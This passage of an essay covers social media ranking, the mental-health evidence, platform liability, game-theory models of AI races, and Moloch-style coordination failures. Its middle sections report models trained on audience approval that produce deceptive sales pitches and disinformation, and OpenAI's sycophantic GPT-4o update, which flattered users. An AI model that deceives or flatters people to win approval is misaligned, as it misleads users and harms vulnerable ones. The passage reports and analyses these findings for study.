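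In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the ranking of one kind of post instead of the whole feed. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, their software moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people. This shifted how warmly people felt about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, which is a small change but over a short time. The experiments are compatible if hostile posts affect readers and a newest-first feed replaces those posts with other political material.

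### What social media does to mood

Facebook spread from one American college to another between 2004 and 2006, which gave economists a natural experiment. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes over the same period at colleges still waiting. Mental health worsened where Facebook arrived, and more students reported that poor mental health was harming their academic work. *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health* (Todesco, 2022) reports increases of 9 percent in depression and 12 percent in generalized anxiety disorder, though other press summaries give 7 and 20 percent.

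This is good evidence about social media but poor evidence about engagement ranking. The site those students joined had profiles and friends but no feed of content, as *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out. The economists' own explanation is that students compared themselves unfavourably with others, which can happen without engagement ranking.

Researchers have also paid people to stop using social media. Before the 2020 election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues compared people who left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks with people who left for one (*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, 2025). On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, the longer break improved scores by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. An improvement of 0.06 would move a person from the middle of the population to about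 the 52nd percentile. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* combines a French experiment from 2022 with earlier ones and finds an average gain of 0.05 standard deviations, but also that people who left knew less about the news.

An average this small can hide serious harm to a few people, and these experiments lasted weeks, while some children use the apps for years. The experiments also removed one person from a network while its other members stayed. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues reported in 2023 that American college students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students kept it. The same students would have paid $28 to have everyone, including themselves, give it up. People can therefore keep using an app they wish nobody used, much as a company in a race can keep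 up its pace even though it would like every company to slow down.

### Liability, age limits and juries

In 1995 a New York court held an online service, Prodigy, responsible for a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress worried that companies would stop moderating, and in February 1996 it passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The law does not treat a website as the publisher of what its users post, and the site can remove posts without losing that protection. This made it possible to run a site with millions of contributors. It also left outsiders to bear most of the harm from users' posts, which economists call an externality. Facebook introduced its news feed ten years later, and in 2023 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations.

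The European Union took a different approach in its Digital Services Act, which began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. These platforms must assess the risks their systems create, including those to minors and elections, and offer a feed that does not depend on profiling the user. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide revenue. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned paid check marks, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not how X ranks posts. If the X experiment's findings hold, being able to switch off a personalised feed may do little for people who have used one for years.

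Australia went further that month and required platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Britain began piloting a similar ban, according to The News International's *'Addictive by design'*.

In the United States, a jury acted before Congress did. On March 25, 2026, jurors in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and failing to warn of the dangers (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Her lawyers got around Section 230 by targeting features the companies had built themselves, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. They also showed jurors an internal Meta document, quoted in Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026), according to which 11-year-olds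 were four times as likely to come back to Instagram as to competing apps, though Instagram's minimum age was 13.

The jury awarded $6 million, including $4.2 million from Meta, which takes in that much in about eleven minutes. The more than 1,500 similar cases behind this one are a greater threat to Meta. The judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and by July both companies were appealing, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The verdict doesn't settle the average effect on users, because jurors had to decide whether these products substantially harmed Kaley, which can be true even if most users come to little harm.

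Researchers still disagree about how large the harm is, but November 2017 is a reasonable starting point for measuring the lag. That month Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said publicly that its founders had set out to consume as much of people's time and attention as possible. The European rules came almost six years later, the Australian age limit eight years later, and the American verdict slightly after that. The Australian law does not change how platforms rank content for adults, and none of these targeted rules or lawsuits changes the advertising model.

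### Moloch's Bargain

An AI model can both rank social media posts and write them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train language models to win over an audience. The title borrows from Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch", about competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value.

The experiment gave three tasks to two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each with 8 billion parameters. In the sales task, a model read a real Amazon product description and wrote a sales pitch. In the election task, it turned a real candidate's biography into a campaign statement. In the social media task, it wrote a post about a news article. The audience was another model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people. Each simulated person read two competing messages, commented on them and chose one.

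El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, discarded the losing message, and trained the model to produce more text like the winner. Text feedback added a second exercise, in which the model also had to predict the comments of all 20 people:

text feedback loss = rejection fine-tuning loss + λ × (error in predicting the comments)

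Here λ sets how much the comments count, and El and Zou set it to 1. The idea is that the model learns more from a comment such as "I like that it says what the case is made of" than from a vote alone.

They then tested the trained models on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description did not mention. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in the article was at least 78. The models made these claims despite instructions to stay truthful.

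The paper's summary reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales alongside 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in votes alongside 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. For social media, it reports 7.5 percent more engagement alongside 188.6 percent more disinformation and 16.3 percent more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The summary's sales and election figures combine results from different models or training methods, whereas the table shows each gain beside the harm from the same trained model.

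| Task | Model and training | Wins against untrained model | Harmful content | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
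| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 30.01% | +12.5% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16.3% |
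| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

A "6.3 percent increase in sales" therefore means that the trained model won 56.3 percent of its contests with the untrained one, where 50 percent would be a tie. Several of the increases are small in absolute terms. For Llama's sales pitches, text feedback added about three misleading pitches per thousand, which is less than the variation in the untrained model's score, from 1.76 to 2.54 percent over three runs of the check. The tripling of disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is much harder to dismiss. But Llama's disinformation on the same task fell, and Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading while their win rate barely rose.

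El and Zou repeated the work with an audience defined by age, income and education instead of life stories. On average, the trained models won by as much as before or more. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric rose again, by an average of 18.0 and 19.3 percent, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The finding that misrepresentation and populist rhetoric increase is therefore fairly solid, while the finding for disinformation depends on the audience.

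El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on real people, who chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent), almost exactly as the simulation predicted. This shows that the persuasion also works on humans. It doesn't show whether feedback from humans would have taught the models to mislead, because a real shopper can check what a watch case is made of or return the watch. El and Zou accept that real feedback might reduce the problem.

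### The flattering update

OpenAI had already trained a model on feedback from real people at a far larger scale. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear "sycophancy."

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about what went wrong. During training, a model learns to write the kinds of answers that score well. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score, and this, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The new version did well on the standard tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI,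 which had no test for sycophancy in its release process, relied on the favorable results and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days later.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They reported that by that April, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure inside the company. The flattering version, known internally as HH, had stood out in testing partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI replaced it with the March version, which Sam Altman also called too sycophantic, and kept that version for months because it was better at mathematics and coding.

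The two journalists found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, some of whom would have had crises anyway, so the count doesn't establish how many the chatbot caused. The training failure is better established, since OpenAI itself traced it to user approval. That failure is the closest real-world match to El and Zou's experiment.

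OpenAI decided that behaviour problems such as sycophancy could block a release. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which outside psychiatrists judged safer but some users found cold. In October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and pointed them to a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

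### Advertising inside the chatbot

ChatGPT had no advertisements during any of this. OpenAI added them in early 2026 to the free version and to Go, the cheapest subscription. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) promised that ads would not influence answers, that the company would not sell conversations to advertisers, and that "we do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It also promised to keep ads away from users the company believed to be under 18 and from subjects such as health and politics.

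ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising income at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, from a service with more than a billion weekly users. That is about a dollar a year per user, compared with the $96 a year that a Go subscriber in the United States pays. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reported in October that ads would reach 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. The company was also adding picture ads and tools that let advertisers trace clicks and purchases, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*.

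OpenAI said in March that ads had not affected its measures of user trust. This is mildly reassuring, but the company chose the measures, and a pilot of a few weeks could not reveal much about gradual change. Advisor Perspectives thought the pledge on time spent would be the hardest to keep. The pledge is also narrower than it sounds. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejected time and clicks as measures of success but said the company did track whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, the kind of measure on which the flattering update had done well.

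Anthropic has ruled out ads in Claude. *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept clearly separate from Claude's answers would give the company a reason to maximise how long users stay and how often they return, while the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also argues that when a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant funded by ads has to consider whether there is something to sell. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers, so forgoing ads costs it less than it would cost a company with a billion mostly free users. Anthropic has left open the possibility of changing this policy and promised to explain why if it does.

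### Do subscriptions change the incentive?

The case that AI companies differ from social media companies is strongest when put as arithmetic. Let m be the minutes a person spends with a chatbot and c the computing cost of each minute. With advertising that brings in r per minute, the profit from that person is

m × (r − c)

With a monthly fee f and a chance q that the person renews, the expected profit is

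f × q − m × c

As long as r is larger than c, an advertising business gains from every extra minute. A subscription business loses money on extra minutes unless they make people more likely to renew, so it should prefer short conversations that solve the problem. OpenAI made roughly this argument in August 2025, when it said that people will decide to subscribe if ChatGPT really helps them.

The weak point is q. People renew when they believe the service is worth the money, and flattery can produce that belief as well as good advice can. GPT-4o's users gave flattering answers a thumbs-up with no advertiser involved. OpenAI also wanted more daily users, even though most paid nothing and each minute of their use cost the company money, because some might subscribe later and a growing audience helped justify its valuation to investors. Competition for users and capital was therefore enough to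 produce the engagement target. A ban on advertising in chatbots would remove only one of the reasons to pursue that target.

Subscriptions still seem to make some difference. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, partly because vocal users hated the flattery and subscribers can cancel. OpenAI's service may soon provide better evidence, because some of its plans carry ads and others don't. If answers grow longer or more inviting on the plans with ads than on the others, advertising is the likely cause.

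Business customers change the incentive more, but only for some kinds of work. An employer who buys code finds out that it is faulty when the program crashes, so flattery is worth little. A retailer who buys sales pitches may be happy with exaggeration, because the shopper is the one harmed. El and Zou found that OpenAI's systems blocked them from fine-tuning a model on election material, but they found no comparable barrier for sales or social media. American law already forbids deceptive selling, whether a person or an AI writes the pitch, but enforcing it would mean finding the two or three misleading pitches in every hundred.

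## 2013 to 2026: models of AI races and what they imply for slowing down

Companies or governments racing to build far more capable AI could harm people who never bought anything from them. Since 2013, researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, to work out when the racers would take that risk. Most of these models look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. The owners of two rival supermarkets that both open on Sundays may be in one, since each would like the day off but neither wants to close alone.

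### The first formal model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team can therefore make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions, but if it wins, its AI is more likely to cause a disaster.

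A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is small, teams differ little in skill, so cutting corners usually decides the winner.

Suppose that n teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is extra danger in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance when

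s = µ / (e × n)

With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

The risk of disaster is higher when teams can see each other's capabilities. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can win with a safety level just below 0.3, and it prefers a 30 percent chance of success to losing. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.2, where the rival could overtake it only by abandoning all precautions. The leader's safety level thus equals its lead. Two capabilities picked at random between 0 and 1 are a third apart on average, so the average chance of disaster is 67 percent.

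The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The result about information is easy to misuse because the teams in the model choose their level of safety only once, so they can't react to one another or keep an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues warned that secrecy could make it harder to build trust.

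### Racing for a prize of negative value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, ask why firms would keep racing if the prize were not worth having, a question the first model leaves out. In their model, firms compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays the firm in reaching AGI.

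Splitting the same resources among more firms makes the race more dangerous, because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

In an invented example, five equally matched firms are each worth 200 today. The first to build AGI gains 100, but there is a 40 percent chance that AGI destroys them all. Even a firm certain to win can expect to lose 20 (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20). A firm that drops out while the others carry on with the same risk can expect to lose 80. If it stays in, it has a one-in-five chance of being first and can expect to lose 68. Each firm therefore stays in, although all five would be better off if nobody built AGI.

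*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating the launch of AGI as an investment that a firm can make now or later. The paper calls the conditions in which firms rush into a losing investment the "suicide region", and it proposes legal liability as the remedy. The faults that could cause extinction could also cause smaller disasters, and a firm that expects to pay for those has a reason to wait, even though a fine would be meaningless after extinction.

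The critical market size also determines whether limits on computing power help. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, they use some of the extra resources to make AGI safer, so a limit could backfire. When there are many, the extra resources make the race more dangerous. Dziuda suggests combining fewer competitors with more support for each. Mergers would not remove the problem, because even a monopolist would consider its own profits when weighing the risk of a catastrophe, and not everything other people stand to lose.

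Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can gain by committing to go more slowly. If rivals believe the commitment, they feel less pressure and slow down too. A public AGI project that put safety first could have a similar effect in some conditions. It would have to stay cautious even when it was losing, because adding an ordinary competitor makes the race more dangerous.

### What one company can achieve alone

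Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gave illustrative numbers for how much rivals would slow down. The model covers the time between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three equal companies each decide how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Going slower delays a company and may lose it the prize, but it gives safety researchers longer to make later systems less dangerous.

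A racing company accepts one more month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard, roughly the total danger over the period, by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, r is how much a company discounts a month's wait, κ is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake. With Gan's values, this is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent. If a common rule slowed every company equally, none would lose ground, and a reduction of 0.25 percent would be enough to justify the month's wait.

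| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The last row is close to a halt in capability research. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and many researchers would consider it far too high. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead, the common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent. The result depends more on the assumption that safety research keeps making progress. If researchers learned nothing in the extra months, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow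 anyone down.

If only one of the three companies cuts its capability research almost to zero, its rivals reduce theirs from 50 percent to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the one the common rule achieves. A smaller cut may even backfire. In Gan's model, rivals respond to it by slowing only if the prize is worth more than N × (N − 2) times what each company would have without the prize, where N is the number of companies. That multiple is 0 for two companies, 3 for three and 15 for five, so rivals are less likely to follow one company's example when there are more companies.

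Safety checks that don't limit speed also reduce risk less than they appear to. Six AI and chip companies agreed to such checks in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. In the model, raising the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk only to 54 percent, because the companies use part of the added safety to go faster. A targeted rule limiting every company's speed would lower the risk far more without changing who owns the companies, but an American rule would not bind a Chinese company.

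### Rival states

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon reduced the contest between two countries to a single choice between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating. In a prisoner's dilemma, two suspects do better if both stay silent than if both confess, but each does better by confessing, whatever the other does.

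The first country to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the left side is 12. If the danger would reduce each country's payoff by 5, each accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 65 instead of 70. If it would reduce each payoff by 20, neither country gains by accelerating alone, so mutual restraint can last. Mutual acceleration can last too, partly because the model assumes that both countries face the full danger as soon as one accelerates, so the second adds none by joining in.

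When the countries choose repeatedly, each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. The threat works best while AGI is distant, provided that both countries benefit more in the meantime from going slowly together than from racing. It also works only if each country can see what the other is doing, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification. For nuclear weapons, verification required a new public body with its own inspectors.

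### Carlsmith's stag hunt

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, argues that people are too quick to assume that AI is a prisoner's dilemma. He writes about capability restraint, which means deliberately slowing or limiting the development of more capable AI so that safety work can keep up. He favours "building the brakes" before anyone is sure they are needed. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country rushes ahead and builds superintelligence, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

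Value a surviving world that your country leads at 1, a shared one at m, one that the rival leads at v, and extinction at 0. If both countries rush, assume that each is equally likely to finish first. Your country can then expect:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9m | 0.4v |
| You rush | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.2v |

If the rival rushes, you do better by rushing too. If the rival holds back, you do better by holding back as long as 0.9m is more than 0.5, that is, when m is above about 0.56. Above that threshold, your best choice is to do what the rival does, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma you would rush either way. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and who each prefer to hunt the stag if they are sure the other will too.

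Carlsmith assumes that the shared world is worth something between the other two. If it is worth exactly the midpoint, m exceeds 0.56 when v is above about 0.11. On these numbers, a government is in a prisoner's dilemma only if it thinks its rival's victory would be almost as bad as extinction. The answer also depends on how much the slower path reduces the risk. If it left a 20 percent risk of extinction instead of 10, m would have to exceed 0.625.

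A stag hunt can still go badly. If m is 0.6 and v is 0.2, holding back together is worth 0.54, only slightly more than the 0.5 from rushing alone. But if the rival rushes, holding back leaves you with 0.08 instead of 0.29. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if you are at least 84 percent sure that the rival will too. If m were 0.9, being 40 percent sure would be enough.

The game changes if countries hold other beliefs about the danger. If a second country rushing would add enough danger of its own, holding back can be a country's best choice whatever its rival does. At the other extreme, the comments under *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describe a "deadlock" in which both sides think the danger is so small that they prefer racing together to pausing together. Neither side would then gain from an agreement to pause.

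### Danger, secrecy and trust

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) calculated where one kind of game turns into another in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can change their speed at any time. Nothing goes wrong while the leading firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle, but beyond that point a disaster could end both firms' profits.

Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the top speed of AI development. Racing is the only outcome when the hazard is below (1 − g) × (α − β), and racing forever at full speed stops being an equilibrium when the hazard is above (1 − g) × α. In between, firms may either race or keep to the pace of safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the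 two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If g rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research makes firms willing to restrain themselves at much lower levels of hazard.

In this middle range, even a small loss can keep a race going. In one of the paper's examples, a leader keeps racing because it would earn 1.5 percent less if it slowed down while its rival raced.

AI companies also use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer delay makes restraint harder to sustain in the middle range, because a cheating firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. This differs from the 2013 result that information is dangerous because firms in their model can punish cheating by racing, which the 2013 teams could not do. In Gan's model, complete openness would replace the common rule. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could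 get ahead, and they would all slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, companies publish late and selectively, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

Faster detection can also do harm when firms distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied firms that can only stop permanently and that suspect their rival might never stop. If both are supposed to stop on an agreed date, each may prefer to wait and check that the other has done so. With fast detection, a firm loses little by waiting, and the agreement can collapse. When detection is faster still, one firm may be willing to stop first, because the other will soon see it and follow. In a worked example with very little trust, detection has to become about four times as fast to get from the point where the agreement collapses to the point where one firm will stop first.

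### Objections to the idea of a race

AI development may have no finish line, but the models of Armstrong, Bueno de Mesquita, Abraham and their colleagues all include a single moment when somebody wins. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a follower can learn from the leader's mistakes. Abraham and colleagues list this among the limits of their model, and they add that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced systems.

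In their formula, if second place is worth 80 instead of 40, the gain from accelerating falls from 12 to 4, so the prisoner's dilemma disappears even when the loss from the danger is only 5. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the race has no finish line and firms earn more the further ahead they are, but they still race if the danger is low.

Talk of an AI race can also help start one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study the risks of AI, warned in 2018 that the language of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was seriously racing. Carlsmith makes a similar point about stag hunts, where a country that assumes its rival will cheat gives the rival a reason to cheat. In the example with m at 0.6, a fall in confidence from 90 to 80 percent is enough to make rushing the better choice. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma for a related reason,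 arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Officials afraid of falling behind might even accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

The Manhattan Project shows that a race can continue after the original reason for it has gone. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German atomic bomb. By 1942, the German army had given up hope of building one during the war, and in late 1944 Allied investigators found documents showing how little progress Germany had made. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed. Better intelligence might have helped in 1942, but by 1944 the project had enough momentum to continue without a German threat. Calmer language would not have stopped it, nor would it stop a rival who is already racing today.

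A more basic weakness is that the modellers choose the payoffs. The value of leading in AI, the chance of a catastrophe and the benefit of a month's delay are guesses, and different guesses turn the same contest into a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a deadlock. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards, but views differ even within the United States, where the president has dismissed the danger while the heads of several AI companies have asked for a slower pace. The models are more useful for identifying what people need to find out. For example, if two governments disagree about the size of the danger, shared research on it may do more to produce an agreement than another round of negotiations.

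### Comparing the models with real behaviour

Some apparent successes of these models don't test them. Gan adjusted the value of a head start until three racing companies spent half of their computing power on capability, so the model did not predict that race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues can explain why company leaders warn of catastrophe while investing billions in AI, but leaders would behave the same way if each sincerely believed that their own company was the safest, or hoped that new rules would keep out smaller competitors.

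In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. If they meant it, the companies are not in a deadlock, but they could still be in a prisoner's dilemma, where players also prefer a joint pause to a joint race. To find out, one would have to see whether a company keeps racing once it is confident that the others have stopped, as a player in a prisoner's dilemma would.

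Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026 is a small test of what happens when one company delays its work. If the theory of commitments is right, Anthropic's rivals should have slowed down a little. Release dates and computing budgets could show whether they did, but such a small slowdown would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in development schedules.

Older cases fit the models in a general way. Biologists kept to Paul Berg's voluntary pause on genetic engineering in 1974, when the danger seemed serious and a delay of a few months harmed most of them little. In RAND's formula, A − B was small and c was large. In 1946 the American and Soviet governments each wanted the other to take the first risk in giving up atomic weapons, and neither did. That outcome fits a stag hunt with low trust, but it is also the normal result of a prisoner's dilemma.

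Laboratory experiments give a cleaner test of the prediction that coordination gets harder as the number of players grows. In 1990 the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil asked students to pick a number from one to seven. Everyone earned the most if they all picked seven, but if anybody picked a low number, those who had picked the highest ones earned the least. In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest choice fell to one within a few rounds and stayed there. Most pairs that stayed together worked their way up to seven, while students whose partners kept changing did less well. The students were playing for a few dollars, so the result can't show how governments would act with far more at stake. But it suggests that an agreement between two governments would be easier to keep than one among half a dozen companies, as long as each government expects to be dealing with the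 other next year.

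## 2014 to 2026: the argument that the system must change first

An agreement between two governments might end one race, but some writers expect the same pressures to start others, over another technology or between other rivals. They conclude that people have to change the system that produces races. Many people who work on AI came across this idea in Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), which gave El and Zou's experiment its name.

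### The lake and the filters

Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, used the name Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice he took from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, for situations that everyone dislikes but nobody can escape alone. One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone runs one, each farm earns $700. A farmer who then switches his filter off earns $999, while the others drop to $699. The others have the same reason to switch theirs off, so the lake ends up as dirty as before.

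Alexander thought that when one company, army or politician gains an advantage by sacrificing something people value, its rivals often have to follow or lose. This happens more slowly when resources are plentiful. It is also limited because starving workers produce little, businesses need customers and staff, and people can agree on rules and enforce them. He feared that technology would weaken most of these restraints. For example, a coffee plantation has to treat its pickers well enough to keep them, but it would no longer need to if someone invented a machine that picks coffee.

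Alexander expected any society that restrained its own competition to lose to societies that had not. He placed his hope in a superintelligent AI that shared human values and could end destructive competition everywhere. This is nearly the reverse of the argument for reforming society before building advanced AI, which people sometimes cite the essay to support.

He also wrote that a government could easily save the lake, and a targeted rule would be enough. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten each month, a $3,000 fine costs each cheat $300 on average, which is more than the $299 a cheat gains.

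*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander's pessimism depends on people being completely selfish, and that making them 95 percent selfish would remove much of it. But in the lake example, a farmer who cared one-twentieth as much about his neighbours' money as about his own would still switch off his filter, because he would count their combined loss of $999 as only about $50. He would have to care almost a third as much about their money as about his own to keep the filter on.

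Real communities have often done better than the one in the lake example, mainly by making rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied villages that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation channels for centuries. In Törbel, Switzerland, a 1517 rule forbade anyone to send more cows to the mountain pasture than he could feed over the winter. In the arrangements that lasted, the users or people answerable to them usually checked that everyone followed the rules, and penalties started small and rose for repeat offenders.

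*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) combines Ostrom's rules with a theory from biology in which competition acts on groups as well as on their members. Suppose two lakes have 100 farms each, and filters are used by 80 percent of farms on the first lake and 20 percent on the second. Cheating is profitable on both lakes, so over ten years these shares fall to 75 and 10 percent. But the cleaner lake prospers and its number of farms grows to 160, while the number on the dirtier lake falls to 40. The overall share of farms with filters therefore rises from 50 to 62 percent. Competition between the lakes added 18 percentage points, and competition within them took away 6.

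Competition therefore does not always favour the reckless, and good rules can make it favour the careful more. Harré treats companies as the groups, with employees and AI agents as their members. The comparison with AI does not hold if one group's failure can ruin all the others, because a well-run lake gains nothing from a neighbouring lake's collapse if the same flood destroys both.

### Corporations as "slow AIs"

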